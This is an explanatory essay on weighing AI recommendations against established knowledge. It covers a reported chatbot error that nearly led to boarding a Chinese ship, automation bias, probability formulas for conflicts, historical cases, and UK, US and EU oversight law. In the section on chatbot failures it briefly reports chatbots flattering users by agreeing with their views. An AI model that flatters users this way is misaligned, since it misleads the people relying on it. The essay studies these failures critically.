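# Challenging AI recommendations that conflict with established knowledge

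## What happens when an AI output contradicts what people know

Officials increasingly work with AI systems that score people, forecast events, summarise documents or recommend a course of action. Sometimes the output conflicts with what an official knows, has on file or can see directly. The official can then follow the output, reject it, test it, or send the question to someone better placed to settle it. They may act on a false answer or reject a true one.

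### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September 2026, described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, "officials dug deeper into the report" (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China*, 2026) and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.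 They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The analyst had first asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest (the list of what it carries) from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to CNN's account, as relayed by the Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

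Later retellings disagree about who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations command analyst, and The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts". CNN's own account credits only "officials" and describes the analyst as the person who put the report together. In CNN's version, the check came only after the report had set an operation in motion.

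The Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* later reported a Defense Department official's response that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Europa Press's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) carried the same statement, which neither confirms nor denies the story. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for inspectors general to investigate. Their request rests on public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

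According to the AFP account in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not learn what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and it did not specify where the ship was bound. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds two gaps that bear more directly on checking: nobody has made public which verification steps the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

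### Terms

An *output* is anything an AI system gives its user, such as a score, forecast, summary, answer or recommendation. The chatbot's identification of the cargo and the formatted report were both outputs. *Established knowledge* is what people accept before the output arrives, including tested findings, official records and direct observation. It can be out of date or wrong, so a conflict alone does not show which of the two is wrong.

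*Provenance* means where a claim came from, including the data, documents and AI steps behind it. The ship report drew on manifest reporting from Hawaii, open-source material and intercepted signals, which a chatbot combined. The finished document looked like a normal intelligence report. Officials apparently learned of the chatbot only when they investigated the report, which suggests the document did not make the AI steps clear.

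Two further terms come from the research on aircraft cockpits reviewed in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output. In one simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and any pilot who complied made this error. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a commission error on a large scale. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The paper's example is a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

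*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output while missing or discounting evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a *weak* form, in which the user does not consult contrary evidence that is within reach, from a *strong* form, in which the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the output anyway. They regard the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. One of their cases is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect, which looks like the strong form. The strong form seems to occur with newer systems too. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that chatbot users rely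 on answers they know to be wrong, and named the habit "cognitive surrender".

Nobody has published the facts needed to classify the ship case. It was weak automation bias if the manifest reporting gave the true cargo and the analyst never went back to it, or strong automation bias if the analyst saw the discrepancy and trusted the chatbot over the manifest. If nothing within reach contradicted the chatbot, it was an ordinary mistake, because the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use requires contrary evidence to be available. They also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. That exclusion may be relevant here, since The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI is pressing analysts to produce and share intelligence faster.

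*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which people reject or discount an automated output that is more reliable than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people often do this after watching a system make a mistake, even when it outperforms them overall. A command that had nearly boarded the wrong ship could easily ignore the next AI-assisted warning, whatever its merits.

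The remaining terms describe how people respond to a conflict. To *challenge* an output is to question it and look for evidence that could show whether it is right. An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. An official can challenge an output, find that it holds up and follow it, or can override it on a hunch without challenging it first. *Escalation* means passing a disputed output to someone with the authority or expertise to settle the dispute. A *challenge record* is a written account of the disputed output, the contrary evidence, the tests made, the decision and the later outcome.

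Finally, *correlated errors* are errors that two sources tend to make on the same cases, so their agreement proves little. A second analyst who asked the same chatbot the same question might well have got the same wrong answer about the cargo. The press coverage of the ship has a similar weakness. A dozen articles agree on the main facts, but nearly all of them draw on CNN, so together they provide about as much evidence as CNN's four sources.

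### Four possible results

An output is either right or wrong, and the official either follows it or rejects it.

| | Official follows the output | Official rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Good result. A true warning leads to an interception. | Missed benefit. A real weapons cargo sails on. Algorithm aversion makes this more common. |
| **Output is wrong** | Commission error, or an omission error where the system wrongly gave no alarm. Automation bias makes both more common. | Good result. On CNN's account, this is how the ship case ended. |

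Wrongly following an AI output is easier to detect than wrongly rejecting one. If the boarding had gone ahead, a search of the cargo would have revealed the error within hours. When officials dismiss a true warning, often nobody checks, and the mistake may never be discovered. An organisation that learns only from its known failures will therefore tend to hear more about wrong outputs that people followed than about right ones they rejected.

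It is also hard to reduce one kind of error without adding to the other. Suppose that 100 outputs conflict with what officials believed, and that 60 of them are in fact right and 40 wrong. (These figures are invented; the real probability that an output is right in a conflict varies with the system and with the official.) Suppose also that a search for an independent source turns up one confirmation for 45 of the right outputs and 5 of the wrong ones, and two confirmations for 30 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. Four simple policies then give these results:

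| Policy | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every output | 40 | 0 |
| Follow if one independent source confirms it | 5 | 15 |
| Follow only if two independent sources confirm it | 1 | 30 |
| Reject every output | 0 | 60 |

Requiring two confirmations instead of one prevents four wrong actions but loses fifteen true warnings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. It could well be worthwhile for a boarding that might start a war with China, but it would be absurd for a reminder to inspect a restaurant. Requiring more of the same test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while a better test can reduce both. If the single confirming source had turned up for 55 of the right outputs and only 2 of the wrong ones, officials would have followed 2 wrong outputs and rejected 5 right ones.

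Testing takes time as well, and waiting is itself a decision. A ship keeps moving while analysts reread its manifest.

### What the output conflicts with

Established knowledge covers very different things, and the kind of knowledge at stake affects how much weight the conflict deserves.

Sometimes an AI output contradicts what a person directly observes. A pilot may read an altimeter that disagrees with the autopilot, or a housing inspector may find that a flat is dry when a model has flagged it for severe damp. The observation is recent and concerns this particular case, about which a model built on past cases may have little information. But people misperceive, instruments fail, and sometimes the observation and the output are about different things. A flat being dry in July does not refute a forecast that it will be damp in January. This kind of conflict can be quick to resolve if the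 observer can look again or have someone else look.

An official record is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on who filled it in and may be out of date. If the ship's manifest had listed machine tools, that would have been a reason to doubt the chatbot, but not a conclusive one, since anyone smuggling weapons components would presumably list something harmless. A record is also a weaker check on an AI system that has already drawn on it. If a model takes an old address from an agency's database, its output will match the database even though both are wrong.

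Conflict with accepted theory or expert consensus is rarer and harder to resolve. A chatbot might recommend antibiotics for a viral infection, or a flood model might predict a river level that hydrologists think is physically impossible. Consensus usually rests on far more evidence than any single output, so an output that contradicts it needs strong support. But consensus is general and may not fit an unusual case, and experts sometimes revise it. An official can rarely settle such a question alone, so it is a good candidate for escalation.

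### How scores and chatbot answers go wrong

A statistical model computes a risk score from a fixed list of inputs. If the model is well calibrated, a score of 80 per cent means that about eight in ten cases with similar inputs have the predicted outcome, so a single case that turns out differently does not show that the model is faulty. A score misleads when an input is out of date or mistyped, when the inputs omit something important about the case, when the population has changed since the model's developers gathered their data, or when the outcome in that data is a poor substitute for the one that matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. These errors tend to repeat across similar cases, so an audit of many decisions has a fair chance of finding them.

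Answers from a *large language model* (LLM), the type of AI system, trained on text, that current chatbots are based on, fail less predictably. An LLM generates its response from patterns in its training data, and NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) explains that the result can be fluent and convincing without resting on evidence. This is usually called *hallucination*. Any sentence may contain an error, and rewording the question may change the answer. The ship case suggests that giving a chatbot real documents does not remove the problem, since the chatbot there had genuine intelligence to draw on and still reached a false conclusion. LLM answers also seldom come with a measured error rate for the question at hand.

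Chatbots also tend to agree with the user. Defense One describes a Princeton paper that found this "sycophantic" manner gives people false confidence and keeps them within the views they already hold. If the answer matches a mistaken belief, the official may never notice a conflict.

The senators' letter, as Gulf News quotes it, includes an example of each sort of failure. Besides the ship case, it cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. That would be a stale input, which a person could in principle find by checking the date of the data. A chatbot's invented cargo has no date to check, so finding it means reading the source documents.

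### Who should do the checking

There are three main views on who should challenge an AI recommendation that conflicts with established knowledge. One is that a trained official must be able to overrule the model, because the official may know something about the case that the model does not. Another is that officials should usually follow the model, because they too often make the decision worse when they depart from it. The third is that institutions should be responsible for testing systems before use and auditing them afterwards, rather than relying on an individual official to catch the error at the moment of decision.

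## How to weigh a model's output against established knowledge

The three views differ over who should do the checking, but each depends on how often a model is right when it contradicts what people already believe. That rate can differ greatly from the model's overall accuracy. For example, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time can be wrong in five out of six of its disagreements with a good source.

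### A formula for conflicts

Suppose a benefits agency needs to know whether each claimant lives alone. A model gives the right answer with probability *m*, and the agency's register, which is the established knowledge here, does so with probability *k*. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the register is right or wrong.

On a yes-or-no question, two sources can disagree only if exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the model is right is m(1 − k), and the probability that only the register is right is k(1 − m). The model is therefore right in this share of conflicts:

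m(1 − k) / [m(1 − k) + k(1 − m)]

With m = 0.95 and k = 0.99, 10,000 claimants divide up like this:

| | Register right | Register wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 9,405 | 95 |
| **Model wrong** | 495 | 5 |

The model and the register disagree about 590 people, and the model is right about 95 of them, or 16 per cent. The model is working as expected, but it makes 500 mistakes where the register makes 100, so most of the disagreements come from the model's mistakes. An official who always followed the model because it is "95 per cent accurate" would introduce 495 errors while correcting 95.

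Now suppose that nobody has updated the register for several years and k has fallen to 0.90. The register is wrong about 1,000 people, there are 1,400 conflicts, and the model is right in 950 of them, or 68 per cent. The model has not changed, so this share is higher than before only because the register is less accurate.

The calculation is easier in odds. A source that is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time has odds of 99 to 1. When the two conflict, the odds that the model is right are its own odds divided by those of the established knowledge. That gives 19 to 99 with the good register and 19 to 9 with the old one. If both sources are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right in a conflict, however accurate they are. If the model contradicts something with a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, such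 as a well-tested physical law, the model's chance of being right is about 0.2 per cent.

If the model has drawn on the register, their errors are not independent. Suppose the model shares 50 of the good register's 100 errors. Those 50 never appear as conflicts, so the model can correct only the other 50. But 450 of the model's own errors still appear as conflicts, so the share of conflicts in which the model is right falls from 16 to 10 per cent.

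When a question has more than two possible answers, such as what a ship is carrying, the chatbot and the manifest can disagree and both be wrong. If two sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers never coincide, both are wrong in 18 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

### Adding evidence from a check

In addition to using m and k, the official can look for more evidence to settle a conflict. The official then multiplies the odds by the evidence's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the model is right divided by the probability of getting it if the model is wrong.

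Suppose the agency sends someone to visit the claimant, and such visits support the model's answer in 90 per cent of cases where the model is right and in 9 per cent of cases where it is wrong. A supporting visit then has a likelihood ratio of 10. It turns odds of 19 to 99 into 190 to 99, which raises the probability that the model is right from 16 per cent to about 66 per cent. A visit that contradicts the model's answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 (10 per cent divided by 91 per cent) and lowers the probability from 16 per cent to 2 per cent.

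All this assumes that the check does not depend on the model's source. If the visitor copies the answer from the model's report, the check will support the model whether the model is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 16 per cent. Even if the visitor copies in only half of cases and makes a proper visit in the rest, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.7, and a supporting report raises the probability only to 25 per cent.

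Asking a second chatbot is the easiest check, but often a weak one. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Using a second, better model therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

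Those figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they do not show how often a second model would expose the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong, which is closer to what an official needs to know. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2 to 47 per cent across four example pairs of models. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that even unrelated models would choose, but their agreement would still mislead the official.

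In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. This contrast is probably too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event will make any set of cautious forecasters wrong together. The models are also fairly old. Still, it would be a mistake to count agreement among three chatbots as three separate confirmations.

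### Weighing the cost of each mistake

A second formula brings in the harm that each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, given all the evidence so far. Let L1 be the loss from following a wrong output and L2 the loss from rejecting a right one. Following the model has an average loss of (1 − p) × L1, and rejecting it has an average loss of p × L2. Following is the better choice when

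p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If wrongly following the model is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the official should follow it only when it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. After one supporting visit, that probability is 66 per cent, so the model is probably right but the official should not follow it yet. A second independent check of the same quality that also supported the model would raise the odds to 1,900 to 99, or 95 per cent, and the official should then follow it.

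The rule can also favour following an output that is probably wrong. If wrongly rejecting an output is nine times as bad as wrongly following it, the threshold is only 10 per cent. A gas alarm with a 16 per cent chance of being right, for example, is reason enough to clear a building.

Another check is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. If L2 is 100 units of harm and L1 is 900, the threshold is 90 per cent. An official who starts with a probability of 16 per cent gains nothing from a single visit, because even a supporting result would raise the probability to only 66 per cent. The visit is worth making only if another check can follow it.

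At 66 per cent, by contrast, rejecting the output immediately has an average loss of 65.7 units. If the official waits for one more check of the same quality, and follows the model only if the check supports it, the average loss falls to 34.3 units. Of that, 27.7 come from wrong outputs that pass the check and 6.6 from right outputs that fail it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself does less than 31.4 units of harm, which is almost certainly true for a decision about housing benefit but might not be for a missile that lands in half an hour.

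### The Soviet missile warning, 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983, a night he later described in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computers showed an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability "highest". Petrov's instructions were to base his decision on the computer readouts and report any attack. Instead he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right.

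The established knowledge was that the United States was not launching a nuclear attack that night, which is true of almost every night. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000 and that the system gave a wrong answer on 1 night in 1,000. By the formula, an alarm would then have only a 9 per cent chance of being real, even though the system is 99.9 per cent accurate.

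The actual early-warning system had a poor record. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the network could probably detect a massive attack but was not dependable for smaller launches. Of the first 13 warning satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Podvig reports that the satellites went on combat duty in 1982 with continuing software problems, and that the 1983 alarm occurred because the software could not cope with reflected sunlight.

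Petrov also had evidence about this alarm. He told a Washington Post reporter that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (quoted in Shipler, 2022). If a report of so few missiles is ten times likelier in a false alarm than in a real attack, the invented 9 per cent falls to 1 per cent. Radar operators told him they had seen nothing, but that may have been weaker evidence than it sounds. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so an empty screen in the first few minutes is almost as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm.

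He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking. If all those levels processed the same satellite signal, as seems likely, one bright reflection could have passed them all.

Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50, so the decision depended entirely on the losses from each possible mistake. Reporting an attack could have led to a nuclear war, while wrongly dismissing one would have deprived the Soviet leadership of minutes of warning. Other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, although Petrov believed that nobody would have contradicted him. He was also not the only source of information, since an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. His decision looks sound given what he knew, but the good outcome adds little to the case for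 it, because someone guessing at 50-50 would also have been right half the time.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's recordings, which show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But the crew told their captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

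The F-14 label came from an operator's mistake. The operator interrogated the airliner's identification signal soon after take-off but left the device set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The label seemed to fit much of what the crew already knew. Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airfield, American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats.

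The sailor who reported the descent had a screen that would have shown a climb. The investigators' medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit an expected story. The formula would not have helped, because the crew misread the correct output and so never noticed that it conflicted with their mistaken belief.

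Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion separately. If they were repeating what they had heard on the ship's internal circuit, they added almost nothing to the first report. The captain's adviser on air defence then passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him.

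The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe thought the error was probably not decisive. He argued that an attacker could also fly in a civilian corridor, and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance.

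Crowe goes too far in treating these signs as if their likelihood ratio were close to 1. An airliner leaving that airport would almost always be climbing in a civilian corridor, while an attacker would do so only sometimes. The signs therefore made it more likely that the aircraft was harmless, though they could not prove it.

The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, and he had already held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Waiting much longer might have left the ship unable to defend itself against a real attack. But checking the altitude on a console would have taken only a few seconds, so it was worth doing even with so little time.

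The US military was investigating itself, and it placed much of the blame on Iran. Its finding that the system was right and the crew was wrong is more credible than its conclusion about blame, because the finding is based on recorded data and faults its own people.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

In September and October 1983, instruments on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured remarkably little ozone over Antarctica. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that scientists at the time expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1 per cent a decade. NASA's software estimated ozone using standard profiles for totals of 200 to 650 Dobson units (the usual measure of the amount of ozone overhead), and it flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, gives the cut-off as 180 units. For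 comparison, ozone over Antarctica in the springs of the 1950s was about 300 units, according to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

Bhartia and McPeters dispute the popular story that NASA ignored the flagged readings until British scientists published their own in May 1985. Both work at NASA, so they have an interest in correcting the story, but they give a detailed timeline. Processing was running months late, and the team did not see the 1983 readings until June 1984. It noticed the problem within hours and ruled out a faulty instrument. It then compared the satellite readings with those from a South Pole ground station it had long trusted, which were about twice as high and looked normal.

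The station's figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, and scientists later retracted them. In October 1984 the team received new measurements from the South Pole, which agreed with the satellite's. The team submitted a summary of its results to a conference that December.

The team's established knowledge was weaker than it seemed because the expected range came from past measurements and from models that did not include whatever was happening in the Antarctic spring. The check against the station was also weaker than it seemed, because a usually reliable station can still be wrong on a given day. An official who treated its figures as final would have rejected a true output. Waiting for another season's measurements was sensible because a few months' delay would do little harm compared with wrongly accepting or rejecting the output.

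Earlier evidence might have made the team less confident in the expected range. In a letter to Physics Today, a former contractor recalls mapping the places where NASA's software had failed to process satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One type of failure occurred mostly over the Antarctic, when readings fell below what he believes was a limit of 200 units. Random faults would not have clustered in one region, so the pattern suggested a real effect or a systematic problem with polar measurements. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey also wrote to a NASA centre about low readings at Britain's Halley Bay station. Bhartia and McPeters say no record shows that anyone forwarded his question to the centre that handled the satellite data.

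### Estimating m and k

Nobody in these cases could have looked up m or k, and officials today seldom can. Small errors in either can change the result a great deal. If k is 0.95 and the model's accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.98, its chance of being right in a conflict is between 32 and 72 per cent. It can be more useful to work out how accurate the model would have to be before an official should follow it without further checks. Against a register with a k of 0.99, and with a threshold of 90 per cent, it would have to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and few officials will have grounds to believe that it is.

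Published accuracy figures can also be too high. Developers sometimes use one LLM to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A model's stated confidence is not a safe substitute for accuracy figures. The false alert Petrov received carried the highest reliability rating available, and in Spiro's study, events that the models rated about 50 per cent likely generally happened less often than that.

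A correct average can hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of claimants and only 59 per cent of the time for the remaining tenth, perhaps people who have recently separated. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. If the old register has a k of 0.90 for everyone, the model is right in 68 per cent of all conflicts with it, but that figure is 92 per cent for the larger group and only 14 per cent for the smaller one. The smaller group produces almost a third of all conflicts, so an official who reviews disputed outputs will see cases where the model is weak far more often than its average accuracy suggests.

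## The view that a trained official must be able to overrule the model

An official can sometimes tell that a case belongs to a group the model handles badly, such as the recently separated claimants in the benefits example. If a claimant mentions in an interview that her husband moved out last month, the official has good reason to trust the model less, and the model has no input for that remark.

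People who hold the first view conclude that an official who knows the case must have the authority to overrule the model, and enough training to know when to do so. They can conclude this without believing that officials usually overrule well.

### The case for the power to overrule

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when facts outside a system have too little effect on its results. The scheme used averaged income to calculate debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed the government. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging spreads the money over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 500 dollars in every fortnight on benefits and to owe part of those benefits back. Her payslips would disprove the debt, but only if someone had the authority to accept them. Zerilli,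 Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, call Robodebt the clearest international example of how not to automate public functions, and note that the courts found it illegal. The case only partly supports the view that an official must be able to overrule the model. The averaging was wrong for everyone with uneven earnings, and correcting the formula's errors by cancelling debts one at a time would have been slow.

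A second argument is about accountability. A minister, a court or an employer can require an official to explain a decision, and discipline them if the explanation is poor. But it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a result they had no power to change. If an agency wants a named person to answer for a refusal of benefits, that person must have been able to grant them.

The third argument is that the agency owes the person affected a meaningful chance to reply. A claimant who receives reasons can respond to them, for instance by pointing out that the income on file belongs to her brother, but a risk score of 80 per cent gives her little to respond to. Her reply also cannot help her unless the official who hears it can change the outcome.

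The argument from local facts works only if officials are right often enough when they overrule the model, which is an empirical question. The other two arguments hold up better when the model is accurate, because a claimant whose case it gets wrong is entitled to an answer even if it gets most cases right. But they apply most clearly to decisions about individuals and would do little to settle a dispute over a flood forecast.

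### Fettered discretion in the United Kingdom

When Parliament gives a minister or a council discretion, meaning a power to decide each case on its merits, British courts expect them to exercise it. They must not *fetter* their discretion by applying a rule so rigidly that they never consider the case, or hand the decision to someone the legislation does not authorise, although a minister's own officials can normally act for the minister. Zerilli and colleagues apply both rules to AI and think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches them. An office-holder who automatically follows an in-house algorithm may be fettering the discretion, and one who automatically follows a product bought from a software company may be delegating it improperly.

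In Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), one of the standard cases, a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal, since the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. The legal difficulty is much the same if an official defers to a risk score in the same way.

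The doctrine allows an authority to have a policy. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, decided shortly afterwards, the House of Lords accepted that a department could follow a general rule on grants as long as it still listened to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, an agency could probably adopt a policy that its officials should normally follow a well-tested score. The policy would become unlawful if officials could not depart from it, or in practice never considered doing so.

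Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify other grounds on which a court might intervene. An official who looks only at the score may have ignored a relevant consideration. An official who uses a score for a purpose its designers did not intend may have relied on an irrelevant consideration, for example by refusing a claim because of a score meant only to decide which claims to examine first. An official who makes too few enquiries before deciding may breach the duty to become sufficiently acquainted with the facts.

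These arguments were largely untested when the two studies appeared. Kazim and Tomlinson wrote that courts had not yet applied the principles to automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues examined France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found none where fairness problems caused by automation bias had been a major concern.

Much of the difficulty is proof. If a refusal letter ignores a medical report the claimant sent, she can challenge the omission without showing why it happened. It is harder to challenge a triage system in which everyone flagged as high-risk receives an adverse decision. Suppose 1,000 people were flagged, the flag is right 95 per cent of the time, and officials followed it every time. They will have followed about 50 wrong flags. The lack of any overrides suggests that nobody was exercising judgement, but officials may have looked carefully and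 found nothing in the files to expose those 50 errors. Even to make this argument, a claimant needs figures on how often officials depart from the system, and Kazim and Tomlinson warn that government may not have collected or published them.

### The agency's record in the United States

American law reaches a similar result by examining the reasons for a decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An action is arbitrary or capricious if, among other things, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it. The court judges the action on the agency's *record*, the evidence and analysis the agency had when it decided. An agency generally cannot rescue a weak decision by giving better reasons after someone sues.

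Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its national limit for ozone. It recommended a cut from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, he argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit on the chatbot's recommendation alone. Its officials would have to review the evidence on health, compare alternatives (including the existing limit) and explain their choice. They could use AI for parts of the work, such as sorting public comments. He quotes an older court decision under which "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer".

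His example of what can go wrong is a review of contracts in the veterans' health system. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, asked an LLM to find contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated the results as candidates for cancellation. The tool apparently picked out contracts for critical safety equipment. It used the wording of the contracts but did not account for what hospitals would lose without the services. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone run it and act on its results. An official who knew how a hospital works could have spotted such errors, and anyone keeping a proper record would have had to address them.

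Coglianese thinks agencies should sometimes prefer a tool's judgement to their own. If a tool performs a specific, repeatable task, an agency can measure its results against real outcomes or human decisions. Where the tool has proved better, he argues, deliberately refusing to use it "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious". An agency cannot validate a tool this way for a one-off policy choice, since it sets only one national ozone limit and cannot count how often the chatbot gets it right.

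The American rule therefore supports overriding less than it first appears to. An official who rejects a validated score on a hunch leaves the agency with as weak a record as one who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it. The power to overrule is easiest to defend when the official can point to evidence about the case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets specific duties for human oversight and divides them between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A benefits agency that buys a scoring system is a deployer. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring, public benefits, asylum and criminal justice.

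Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
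- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, the article also requires in most cases that at least two competent people separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

Article 26, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". An official who understands the model but needs a manager's permission to depart from it would arguably lack the authority. Even an official with that authority would lack the support if they had only two minutes per case.

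Article 4 covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It is the broadest of the three because it applies to AI systems generally. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in July 2026, has weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

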